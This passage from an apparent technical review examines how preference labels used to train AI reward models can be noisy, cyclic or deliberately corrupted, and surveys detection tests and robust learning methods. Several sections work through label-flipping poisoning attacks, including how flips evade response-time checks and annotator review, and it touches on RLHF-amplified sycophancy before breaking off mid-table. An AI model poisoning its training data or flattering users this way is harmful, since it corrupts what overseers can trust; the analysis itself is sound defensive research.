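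The theorem depends on the well-established finding that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. In the model, each choice depends on the person's underlying preference plus noise that averages zero, and the further this sum is from zero, the faster they choose. Errors tend to be slow because the noise that causes them often outweighs the preference only slightly. If a person chooses x most of the time but actually prefers y, the sums must be further from zero when they choose y, so that the average still favours y. They would then choose y quickly, and the condition would fail.

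In the earlier example of lopsided noise, the person values a more than c. Two times in three, the sum is −0.5 and they slowly pick c. The rest of the time, it is +7 and they quickly pick a. The person picks c in 200 of 300 choices, but a is ahead at short time limits, so the analyst can't conclude that the person prefers c.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments. In the first, 60 people each made 960 choices between lotteries. In the second, 30 people each made 200 choices among five lotteries, which ranged from a 41 per cent chance of $400 to a 29 per cent chance of $500. Two participants in the second experiment had similar choice rates but different results. The table identifies each lottery by its prize.

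| Participant | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 26 | $500 over $475: 55% | $475 over $450: 80% | $450 over $500: 60% | 1.95 |
| Subject 27 | $400 over $425: 65% | $425 over $450: 90% | $450 over $400: 60% | 2.15 |

Both participants violated weak stochastic transitivity. Subject 26's response times met the condition for the first two pairs but not for the third, so noise could explain that cycle. Subject 27's response times met it for all three pairs, so if stronger preferences lead to faster choices, no combination of transitive preferences and noise can explain that subject's data. The choice rates alone would not have shown this, because with 20 choices per pair, a triangle sum of 2.15 is only 0.9 standard errors above the limit for mixtures of rankings.

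The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the true choice rates and response-time distributions. With 20 choices per pair, the estimates of both are rough. Subject 26's 55 per cent, for example, is only 11 choices to 9. The results for individual participants are therefore less certain than the theorem might suggest.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call a set of options a revealed cycle if the method reveals the preference for every pair around it, whether or not those preferences are transitive. On average, 21 per cent of possible cycles were revealed in the first experiment and 54 per cent in the second. The median participant had cyclic preferences in 19.69 per cent of their revealed cycles in the first experiment and 9.09 per cent in the second. On average, the method confirmed 19 per cent of a participant's apparent violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the first experiment and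 40 per cent in the second, and many of the others were inconclusive.

Applying the method to labels on text would be harder. It requires the same relationship between speed and strength of preference for both options (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024, *Time is Knowledge*). This could fail if labellers pick the first answer as soon as they like it but read both answers before picking the second. Pooling labels from different people causes another problem, because fast readers supply most of the early choices. Benkert and colleagues suggest dividing each response time by the time the same person took on a baseline question, such as one about their background. Even then, reading time could hide the differences caused by strength of preference. The lottery choices took about two seconds on average in the first experiment without a time limit and 1.5 seconds in the second, whereas labellers may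 need minutes to read two long answers.

The method separates cyclic preferences from noise, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did not design it for people who deliberately answer falsely. An annotator who has agreed to always pick c over a can do so immediately, and the condition will then hold for c.

Altered labels can also pass the test. Suppose people with 4:2:1 strengths choose a over c 240 times in 300, and an attacker flips 140 of those labels at random without changing the response times, leaving a with 100 wins. The responses with flipped labels are as fast on average as a's remaining wins, so at any time limit we would expect c to gain more wins from the flips than a has left. The condition therefore holds for c over a. It also holds for a over b and b over c, whose labels the attacker didn't change, so the analyst would find a cyclic preference that nobody has.

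Response times might still contain some evidence of this attack. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if response times depend only on the strength of preference, people make their less common choice more slowly on average. After the attack, option a is the less common choice, but people still chose it faster on average because all its remaining wins are genuine. However, an attacker who can edit the response times could remove this evidence, and honest groups with strong opposing views could also choose quickly on both sides.

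### Asking annotators to confirm their labels

A project could ask annotators whether their recorded choices are correct, but Wu's experiment suggests that most people would not report altered labels. Wu asked 50 annotators recruited online to compare 20 pairs of AI responses each. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed them on a new page the response they had supposedly selected and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, this was the response they had rejected. Only 11 annotators ever pointed this out, in 18 of the 200 cases.

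The 91 per cent figure probably overstates how many swaps went unnoticed, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the annotator mentioned it in their explanation without prompting. In 69 cases, the explanation matched the annotator's original choice, while in 42 it matched the substituted response. Another 71 explanations were too vague to classify. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The page also showed only one response, whereas professional labelling platforms often show both. But a false label still ends up in the project's data if the annotator notices it and doesn't mention it.

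If annotators reviewed all 140 flipped labels in the attack on a versus c and objected at the same rate as in Wu's experiment, the project would receive only about 13 objections. A review of ten flipped labels would produce no objections 39 per cent of the time. A lack of objections is therefore weak evidence that the labels are sound. An objection can be much stronger evidence of tampering if people rarely object to unaltered labels.

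A better approach is to ask annotators the question again without showing them the recorded answer, and compare their new answer with it. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices changed what they chose later, so showing annotators a false label first could lead them to adopt it.

### Combining two observations

An analyst can combine two checks using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of an attack by how much more likely each observation is under an attack than without one. Suppose fresh labels on a versus b and b versus c match the old ones, so either the cycle is genuine or someone flipped 140 of the labels on a versus c. The analyst starts with a 1 per cent probability of an attack, or odds of 1 to 99.

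The first observation is that a wins seven of ten fresh comparisons with c. The probability of a win for a is 4/5 after an attack and 1/3 if the cycle is honest, so the ratio is

(0.8⁷ × 0.2³) / ((1/3)⁷ × (2/3)³) ≈ 12.4

The second observation comes from a review of 20 stored labels that favour c, each from a different annotator. Two annotators object. In an attack, 70 per cent of the labels that favour c are flips (140 of 200). Suppose annotators object to 9 per cent of flipped labels, as in Wu's experiment, and to 1 per cent of genuine ones. The second rate is an assumption made for this example. The chance of an objection is then 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 6.6 per cent after an attack and 1 per cent otherwise. The ratio is

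(0.066/0.01)² × (0.934/0.99)¹⁸ ≈ 15.3

The odds of an attack become

(1/99) × 12.4 × 15.3 ≈ 1.9

This is a probability of about 66 per cent, compared with 11 per cent after the fresh labels alone. The result depends heavily on how often people object to genuine labels. If they object to 3 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent, the second ratio falls to 2.6 and the final probability to about 25 per cent.

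Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two observations are independent under each explanation. Once we know whether an attack happened, seeing the fresh labels shouldn't change how many annotators we expect to object. This assumption could fail if the project has edited response c since people first labelled it. New labellers might like the edited version less, and the original annotators might object because they don't recognise it. Both observations would then have the same innocent cause, and multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence for an attack.

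## Choosing a learning method when the cause is uncertain

After these checks, an analyst may estimate the probability of an attack at 25 or 66 per cent and still have to train a system. Some learning methods keep the Bradley-Terry model and discount the labels that don't fit it, while others keep the labels and use a more flexible model.

### A separate offset for every label

Bukharin and colleagues call their method R3M. It adds an offset δ to the Bradley-Terry formula, with a different value for every label:

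P(recorded choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ)))

A large enough offset makes any label probable, so free offsets could explain the whole dataset and leave the scores with nothing to do. R3M therefore penalises them. For each label, it minimises

−ln P(recorded choice) + λ|δ|

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the price of one unit of offset. Because the penalty depends on the absolute value, it can keep offsets at exactly zero instead of merely making them small.

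Training alternates between two steps. With the scores held fixed, the algorithm first calculates the best offset for each label:

δ = max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

If the scores already give the recorded choice a probability of at least 1 − λ, the offset is zero. Otherwise, the offset raises the probability to exactly 1 − λ. The algorithm then holds the offsets fixed and adjusts the scores as usual.

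An ordinary label with probability P has a pull of 1 − P on the scores. A label with an offset has a pull of λ, so R3M limits the influence of a surprising label without removing it. If a, b and c have strengths of 4:2:1, a label preferring c to a has probability 0.2 and would ordinarily have a pull of 0.8. With λ = 0.5, R3M reduces that pull to 0.5.

The table compares ordinary fitting with R3M at λ = 0.5, using 300 labels per pair. In the attacked data, someone has flipped 90 labels to make a and c tie.

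| Data | Method | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Clean | R3M | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Attacked | Ordinary | 56% | 56% | 61% |
| Attacked | R3M | 60% | 60% | 70% |

R3M recovers part of a's true lead over c after the attack. But it also exaggerates every preference in the clean data, because it gives less weight to honest people who chose the weaker response. Part of the lead it appears to recover comes from the same exaggeration.

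### Why R3M suits rare errors

Bukharin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in the scores. The limit grows with s/n, where s is the number of labels with a true offset and n is the total number of labels. As the dataset grows, the s/n term shrinks towards zero if the number of wrong labels stays at 90, but not if 10 per cent of labels are always wrong.

However, the theorem doesn't show that the offsets help. It uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above, which makes every offset zero. The limit therefore applies equally to ordinary fitting with bounded scores, and the evidence for preferring R3M comes from its experiments.

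In one of these, Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on labels generated from a known reward, with the labels flipped on the clearest comparisons. The table shows the average return as a share of the return achieved with the true reward, first for ordinary fitting and then for R3M.

| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.19, 0.29 |
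| 12.5% | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.75, 0.82 | 0.15, 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.26 | 0.08, 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of the nine cases, although results varied widely between the ten runs of each. With a quarter of the labels flipped, neither method came close to the return available from the true reward.

R3M is poorly suited to a departure that affects every comparison. Suppose labellers favour whichever answer comes first, which multiplies that answer's odds of being chosen by 1.5. Every label then has a true offset of 0.41 towards the first answer, so s equals n. R3M would leave many of these offsets at zero and give large ones to the labels that fit worst. A model could describe the same bias with one extra term for position.

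Bukharin and colleagues also applied R3M to two public datasets without flipping labels. It gave offsets to 1.2 per cent of the labels on dialogue and 10.8 per cent of those on summaries. Language models trained with R3M beat a reference model in 64.1 and 62.1 per cent of comparisons, against 59.9 and 57.7 per cent for ordinary DPO, with Claude 3 as the judge. Bukharin and colleagues take these results as evidence that the datasets contain noisy preferences. But an offset shows only that a label is improbable under the fitted scores. In the clean example with λ = 0.5, R3M gives offsets to all 260 honest labels that favour the weaker response.

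### When the chance of a flip depends on the example

R3M assumes that few labels are wrong but assumes no pattern in which ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) look for a pattern in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They assume that a person first chooses honestly according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that a distraction or a malicious edit may then reverse the label. The formula for random flips, (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), still gives the probability of the recorded label, but the flip chance ε differs between examples. A logistic model estimates ε from the lengths of the two responses, their perplexity (how hard a language model finds the text to predict) and the difference between their scores. Training alternates between updating this model and updating the language model.

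The table shows how strongly one label pulls on the scores in the 4:2:1 example.

| Chance of a flip | Label for a over c | Label for c over a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.17 | −0.10 |

When a label has a 0.5 probability of being flipped, it gives the learner no information. Above 0.5, the learner treats the label as evidence for the opposite choice. R3M can't do this, because its labels can only move the learned reward toward the recorded choice.

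Flips are hard to tell apart from preferences. If a beats b two times in three, the honest rate of choosing a could be 2/3 with no flips, 4/5 with a flip chance of 2/9, or 1 with a flip chance of 1/3. Xu and colleagues prove that training recovers the clean-data solution if the flip chances are correct, and that the flip model converges if the preference probabilities are correct. Neither result shows that the method can learn both from the same labels.

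The method assumes that honest choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it attributes any systematic misfit to flipped labels. It can explain the 2/3 cycle by giving a, b and c strengths of 4:2:1 and each label comparing a with c a 7/9 chance of being flipped. If a and c differ more in length than the other pairs, the method could learn this explanation and train on the labels for that pair in reverse. It would then rank a above b and b above c, even if the cycle came from honest choices.

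An attacker who knows which features the method uses could also choose pairs that look unlikely to have been flipped. Yang and colleagues observe that earlier robust methods for stored preference data addressed random noise and left a gap in defences against attacks aimed at a particular target.

### Counting irrational buyers as corruption

Theorists have also asked how much harm a limited amount of error can do, whatever its cause. In *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents*, Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues (2020) study a seller who prices apartments. A buyer values an apartment at a weighted sum of its features, such as location and cleanliness, and the seller sees only whether the buyer accepts the price.

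The standard approach discards every set of weights that contradicts an answer, so one wrong answer can permanently rule out the correct set. For example, if an apartment is worth $70 to buyers but one irrationally refuses it at $50, the seller discards every value above $50, including the right one.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues first assume the seller knows an upper limit, C, on the number of irrational buyers. Their method discards a set of weights only when more than C answers contradict it, so it never discards the true weights. With d features, the seller collects 2d(d + 1)C + 1 informative answers before each round of discarding. For five features and up to three irrational buyers, that is 181 answers. A more elaborate version doesn't require the seller to know C, and its guaranteed limit on total loss grows roughly in proportion to C.

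C includes every buyer who departs from the assumed model, whether they are careless or malicious or have preferences that a weighted sum can't express. This works well if such buyers are rare. But if location matters only for large apartments, a weighted sum of separate features will be wrong for many buyers, and C will grow with the number of sales. The guarantee then becomes worthless, even though every buyer is choosing sensibly.

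### Why a persistent error never averages out

The harm from a persistent error is easier to see in a linear bandit, where a learner repeatedly chooses an action, sees a noisy reward, and assumes that the average reward is a weighted sum of d features.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies a setting where an adversary can alter each reward after seeing the learner's action. If the sizes of the alterations add up to C over K rounds, the paper's algorithm has regret of order d√K + dC, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bounds. The algorithm gives less weight to observations from actions whose rewards are still very uncertain, because a false reward could do the most damage there.

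He and colleagues treat misspecification as a special case of corruption. If the linear model is wrong by at most e in every round, the errors add up to at most Ke. Substituting Ke for C gives regret of order

d√K + dKe

When both terms are divided by K, the first shrinks as the learner gains experience, but the second stays at de. The table gives each term per round for 16 features, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

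| Source of regret | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| Corruption totalling 100 | 0.16 | 0.0016 |
| Model error of 0.01 in every round | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The same error, with a specialised method | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Specialised methods for misspecification replace d with √d in the second term. They reduce the loss per round from a persistent error but don't make it shrink over time.

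When the learner doesn't know C, He and colleagues' algorithm is guaranteed to keep its regret near d√K only if C is at most √K. If every round has an error of 0.01, C exceeds √K once there are more than 10,000 rounds. They prove that any algorithm that performs nearly optimally without corruption has the same limit.

*CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result: when a fixed share of the observed rewards may come from any source, a valid confidence interval for the true average requires an upper limit on that share. The paper also extends its algorithm to rewards that only approximately follow the assumed normal distribution, so the same approach covers a wrong model.

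Preference labels have the same problem. Suppose a beats b in two thirds of a very large dataset, and a bad source supplied at most 10 per cent of the labels. Among the honest labels, a could win anywhere from 63 to 74 per cent of the time, and more labels of the same kind won't narrow the range. Without the 10 per cent limit, a's win rate among the honest labels could be anything.

### Errors that depend on the learner's choices

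Unlike an attacker, a wrong model doesn't react to what the learner does. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction precise by measuring corruption in two ways. One measure adds up the error on the action chosen in each round, which corresponds to an adversary who acts after seeing the choice. The other adds up the largest error on any available action in each round, which corresponds to an adversary who must act before the choice.

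The extra regret is of order d times the first total or √d times the second. If the model error is the same size for every action, the two totals are equal, so the smaller factor, √d, applies. To achieve this, the learner has to choose its actions partly at random. Otherwise an adversary who acts first could predict the learner's choice and corrupt only that action.

A persistent error can also stop mattering if it affects only bad actions. Suppose the model's error for each action is at most m times the action's shortfall from the best one. The errors then add up to at most m times the learner's regret, R. Substituting mR for C gives, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

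R ≤ d√K + dmR

If dm is at most 1/2, R can't exceed 2d√K, so the persistent error no longer adds a term proportional to K. Liu and colleagues turn this idea into a general reduction that lets algorithms built to withstand corruption handle such a model error too. These algorithms need a corruption limit in advance, which Liu and colleagues also have to deal with.

The reduction requires m to be at most about 1/d. Liu and colleagues' specialised algorithm tolerates errors up to about 1/√d, and they show that learning can fail beyond that. With 16 features (d = 16), these limits are roughly 1/16 and 1/4, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

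The result relies on the learner moving towards good actions, where the model of human choice is accurate. A reward model trained on a stored dataset can't do this, so labels comparing two terrible responses still influence its scores, even if the final system would never produce either response.

### Human errors that fade

People might make fewer mistakes as they gain experience with a system. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that repeatedly offers a person two options. In round t, the person may misjudge the difference in value by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. If the constant is 1 and ρ is 0.75, the largest possible error falls from 1 in the first round to 0.1 in round 10,000.

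Over T rounds, these errors can add up to order T^ρ. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in some problems, every learner has regret of at least order

d × max(√T, T^ρ)

even if it knows ρ. They also give an algorithm that achieves this rate apart from logarithmic factors. When ρ is at most 0.5, the errors fade quickly enough not to change the rate. When ρ is 0.75, they raise the regret over 10,000 rounds from order 100d to order 1,000d.

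Earlier work had found the same order for arbitrary corruption with the same total. Cheng and colleagues say this is only a hint that fading human error is no easier to learn from than arbitrary corruption. Their options vary continuously and have strictly concave values, while the earlier results cover either a finite list of options or values that are linear in the options' features. The earlier adversaries could also reverse a choice, whereas the errors in Cheng and colleagues' setting only shift its probability. Whether arbitrary corruption is harder in their setting remains open.

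The bound also concerns the worst errors that the fading limit allows, so ordinary human mistakes may do less harm than an attack. But knowing only that they fade at a given rate is not enough to show that they do.

### Models that allow cycles

Instead of discounting a misfit, an analyst can use a model that has room for it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace each response's single score with a list of numbers. In the smallest version, responses x and y have two numbers each, and the log-odds of choosing x over y are

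x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

If the second number is 1 for every response, this becomes x₁ − y₁, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Letting both numbers vary makes cycles possible.

For example, if a has the numbers (1, 0) and b has the numbers (0, 0.69), a beats b two times in three. Changing only the numbers for c then lets the model fit each of the following datasets exactly.

| Data | Numbers for c | a over b | b over c | a over c |
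|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 4:2:1 | (−1, 1.39) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| 90 flips on a versus c | (−1, 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 cycle | (−1, −0.69) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

An attacker's flips therefore leave no misfit to detect. Zhang and colleagues prove that lists of 2k numbers can represent any table of log-odds among k responses, so larger attacks leave no misfit either.

In practice, a neural network computes the numbers from the text, which makes a single isolated flip harder to fit. But the similar flips that suit a small budget would give the network a pattern to learn.

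In Zhang and colleagues' tests on cyclic preferences, their model predicted 100 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 50 to 63 per cent for a Bradley-Terry model. However, they had built the cycles by switching between the criteria in the UltraFeedback dataset, which are honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and following instructions. One cycle could rank A above B on honesty, B above C on helpfulness, and C above A on honesty.

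Judged by honesty alone, the responses would have the consistent order C, A, B. The test shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that any labeller has cyclic preferences. An analyst who knows which criterion each label uses could score each criterion separately, which would remove the contradiction without a cyclic model.

The benefits on ordinary data are less clear. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the best version raised average accuracy from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent with a small language model and from 90.6 to 91.9 per cent with a larger one. When Zhang and colleagues used the models to train a chat assistant for three rounds, the flexible model gave higher win rates in all four comparisons. But it also led to longer answers, and its win rates were lower in all four on a measure that corrects for length.

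### Splitting a ranking from a cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep a single score for each response and add a cyclic part:

log-odds of x over y = r(x) − r(y) + cyclic part

For each response, the cyclic part must average zero across all the responses it could be compared with. This makes the split unique, except that a constant can be added to every score. For three equally weighted responses, the size of the cyclic part on each pair is one third of the loop sum used to test the Bradley-Terry model.

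The table shows the split for four datasets, with the scores centred on zero. In the last row, the attacker spreads 90 flips over all three pairs so that a and b tie while the data still fit the Bradley-Terry model.

| Data | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Cyclic part per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 4:2:1 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 90 flips on a versus c | 0.23 | 0 | −0.23 | 0.46 |
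| 2/3 cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90 flips on all pairs | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.67 | 0 |

Discarding the cyclic part and keeping only the scores does not reliably remove corruption. The attack on a versus c changes both parts, so a's lead over c would still be 0.46 instead of 1.39. The attack in the last row changes only the scores, so discarding the cyclic part would not repair it.

Huang and colleagues had a different purpose. They prove that Zhang and colleagues' model, with lists of any fixed length, can't always represent both a complicated cycle and a response that beats everything in it. Adding a separate score solves this, because a high enough score can outweigh the cyclic part.

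The gains on real data were small. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy was 57.6 per cent with a small language model, compared with 56.4 for the best alternative. With a larger model, it was 71.0 per cent, compared with 70.1 for the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues also tested mixtures of rankings and cycles, but they constructed these from UltraFeedback's separate ratings, as Zhang and colleagues had.

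The trained model doesn't separate the two parts cleanly, either. The theory requires the vectors behind the cyclic part to average zero, but in one trained model these vectors, each of length 1, averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore contain some of the ranking. An analyst shouldn't treat its size as a direct measure of how intransitive people are.

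### Using trusted labels to choose

Held-out labels from the stored dataset may contain the same flips as the training data, so they aren't enough to decide which kind of method to use. Fresh labels collected through an independent channel give a better test.

In the attack with 90 flips, R3M with λ = 0.5 predicts that a will beat c in 70 per cent of comparisons, while a model that fits every pair predicts 50 per cent. With 100 fresh labels, these predictions are about four standard errors apart. If a wins about 50 of the 100, the stored tie appears to be genuine and the model that fits every pair is the better choice.

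If a wins about 80, R3M is closer but still underestimates the lead. The analyst can do better by replacing that pair's stored labels with fresh ones, then fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model once fresh labels on the other pairs match the old ones.

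## What each wrong diagnosis costs

Fresh labels can be slow or expensive to collect, so an analyst may have to act on an uncertain diagnosis. Discarding honest labels removes real preferences from the data, while keeping corrupted ones lets an attacker influence the system. The 2/3 cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 200 to 100, illustrates both mistakes.

### Treating honest choices as corruption

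Suppose the cycle comes from three equal groups of labellers, with rankings abc, bca and cab, and nobody has altered a label. An analyst who blames an attack on the comparisons between a and c might reverse 140 labels, so that option a wins 240 of the 300 comparisons. The data would then show four in five people preferring a to c, when two thirds prefer c to a.

Removing labellers does similar damage. If the analyst mistakes the bca group for attackers and deletes their accounts, the remaining labellers all choose a over b and split evenly on the other two pairs. Response a then wins 75 per cent of its comparisons, c wins 50 per cent and b wins 25 per cent. The deleted group's favourite, b, falls from a three-way tie to last place, and the same would happen to the favourite of either other group if the analyst removed that group instead.

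*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled user feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly harms those who need the money. If 20 per cent of labellers have low incomes and always favour the grant information, a filter that removes consistent dissenters would delete all their labels, leaving the project with no evidence that anyone wanted the information.

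Filtering can also change results on real data. In Ghafouri and colleagues' simulations, keeping only the more consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on a reported 18.6 per cent of prompts.

### Treating corruption as honest choice

Suppose everyone shares the 4:2:1 strengths and an attacker flipped 140 labels on a versus c. An analyst who believes the cycle is honest and fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model will get three equal scores, because each response wins half its comparisons and, with equal numbers of labels per pair, the fit ranks responses by their average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ranking by average win rate amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count.

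The fit gives the three responses equal scores whichever explanation is true. If there was an attack, the scores don't show that 80 per cent of honest choices favour a over c. If there were three groups, the scores don't show the disagreement, and a system trained on them will treat the responses as interchangeable although every labeller has a clear favourite.

The attacker needs only one more flip on a versus c to break the tie. Response c then has 301 wins, b has 300 and a has 299, so a system that always picks the highest-scoring response will pick the one people like least. A model that allows cycles would learn c's false lead over a exactly.

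The ranking can also change without an attack. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry ranking may not match average win rates when some pairs appear more often than others. Suppose the analyst adds 300 new labels on a versus c from the three honest groups. The new labels repeat the old 2-to-1 result, but the fit now ranks c first, b second and a last, and predicts that c will beat a 57 per cent of the time. Giving each pair the same total weight restores the tie.

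Some false labels come from people who sincerely want a particular response to win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses abc, from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them bca. Most people prefer a to either alternative, but b has a higher average win rate, 70 per cent against 60, because everyone prefers it to c. If just over a fifth of all annotators falsely report preferring c to b, a moves into first place. By the definitions used here, their labels on b versus c are corrupt but their other labels are honest, so deleting their accounts would remove honest labels along with corrupt ones.

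### How much a wrong model matters by itself

A wrong model of human choice can distort what a system learns even if nobody has tampered with the data. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study this problem for systems that infer a reward from demonstrations, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure how far the assumed model is from a person's actual behaviour using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they become more different.

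Their first theorem is discouraging. Take any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any limit ε above zero. There is a possible person whose behaviour stays within ε of the model in every situation and for every reward, but for whom

squared error in the inferred reward > 1/2 × the largest possible squared error

The error here is the distance between the true and inferred values of the parameters that specify the reward. The theorem doesn't require the person to behave out of character, because every action in the dataset is the one they were most likely to take.

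In Hong and colleagues' example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. The person values low numbers if a parameter θ is near 0, and high numbers if it is near 1. The learner sees a single action close to 1, assumes Boltzmann rationality, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact, this person's θ is near 0, but they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around the observed action, which makes them about a billion times more likely to choose a number there than the model predicts. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, they will still choose from it only about six times in 10,000. The assumed model therefore describes the person's general behaviour almost exactly, but greatly underestimates the probability of the one action in the dataset.

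This requires an error exactly where the learner has data. An attacker might arrange that, but an ordinary human bias is unlikely to produce it. The single action is also a poor sample of what the person usually does. And because the theorem requires continuous actions, it doesn't apply directly to preference labels, which have only two possible values.

The second theorem is more encouraging. It assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least some fixed amount m. Roughly, if increasing a parameter has started to make an action less likely, increasing it further can't make the action more likely again. Under this assumption,

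expected squared error ≤ (2/m) × average KL divergence

The average is over the situations the person encounters. If m is 0.1 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.2. Halving the divergence halves this limit, so a more accurate model of people gives a tighter guarantee.

Hong and colleagues show that the assumption can fail even in a simple navigation task. In a three-by-three grid, moving up from the centre is the best choice when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The probability of moving up can therefore fall and then rise as the parameter increases.

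Hong and colleagues then tested more natural errors. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal or settle for a nearer waypoint, while avoiding lava. Moves went in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time. The learner inferred how much the goal was worth from the behaviour of a person who either underestimated the risk of a wrong move or gave too little weight to future rewards. They also used the game Lunar Lander, where the learner inferred the position of a landing pad from how a player steered. Some simulated players misjudged the effect of the engines, and others were still learning to play. In both environments, the error in the inferred reward increased with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally.

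For a test with real people, the researchers collected games from 10 players, who often crashed because they didn't properly account for gravity. They trained a program to imitate these players, then gradually changed the learner's assumed model from near-optimal play to the imitation. The reward error fell as the model became more accurate. However, each change moved the model directly towards an accurate one. Researchers trying to improve a model of human choice might instead correct one bias and leave another that had partly cancelled it out.

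The theory is much less reassuring about specific biases. The gridworlds have five possible actions and a goal worth 3, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.98. With these values, Hong and colleagues' limit on the KL divergence is 75,000 times the error in the person's beliefs about where moves lead, so their experiments are better evidence than this limit that small errors do little harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models could cause large reward errors but that more accurate models reduced them.

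### Small errors that reverse a preference

A small numerical error can reverse a preference. If a's true score is 0.01 higher than c's but the learner infers that it is 0.01 lower, the learner ranks them in the wrong order. Doubling every score, however, can change the numbers greatly without affecting the ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore object to measuring reward error by squared distance. They use a measure that is 0 when two rewards rank all possible policies (rules for choosing actions) identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

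They prove that, by this measure, no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to even arbitrarily small errors. With the scores above, for example, people who slightly prefer a choose it over c 50.25 per cent of the time, while people who slightly prefer c choose a 49.75 per cent of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse the two. This fits Wu's finding that label flips on close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal.

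The theorem describes the worst case, and people who are almost indifferent between the answers lose little if they get the wrong one. But the error can become serious if training repeatedly pushes a system in the wrong direction.

The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error about how people choose if the learner only needs to identify the best policy. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that it identifies that policy correctly if people take every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. Suppose people value a most, then b, then c, but choose them 50, 20 and 30 per cent of the time when all three are available. The Boltzmann model will wrongly rank c above b but still identify a as the best.

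The full ranking of policies is correct in general only if the model's sole mistake is its value for the rationality coefficient β. Suppose the true values of responses a, b and c are ln 4, ln 2 and 0, so that always giving b is exactly as good as tossing a coin between a and c. If some other departure from the model leads people to choose the responses 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, the learner will rank the individual responses correctly but wrongly conclude that always giving b is better than tossing the coin. A model that assumes people always act optimally has no tolerance for error.

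For behaviour over time, the learner also needs to know how much people discount future rewards. Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny mistake in the discount rate can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one, but Hong and colleagues' limit shrinks as this mistake gets smaller. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity and a single best-fitting set of reward parameters, while Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function. An analyst who can justifiably rule out most reward functions may therefore get more reliable results than Skalse and Abate's theorem suggests.

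### A Bradley-Terry fit that reverses a comparison

With preference labels, a wrong model can even change which of two groups of responses appears better. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give an example with four responses to a user who holds a false belief. Two agree with the user and two correct the mistake. The table shows the four comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response. The weights reflect how often a language model produces each response.

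| Comparison | Weight | Agreeing response wins | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree 1 and Correct 1 | 12.5% | 41.4% | 40% |
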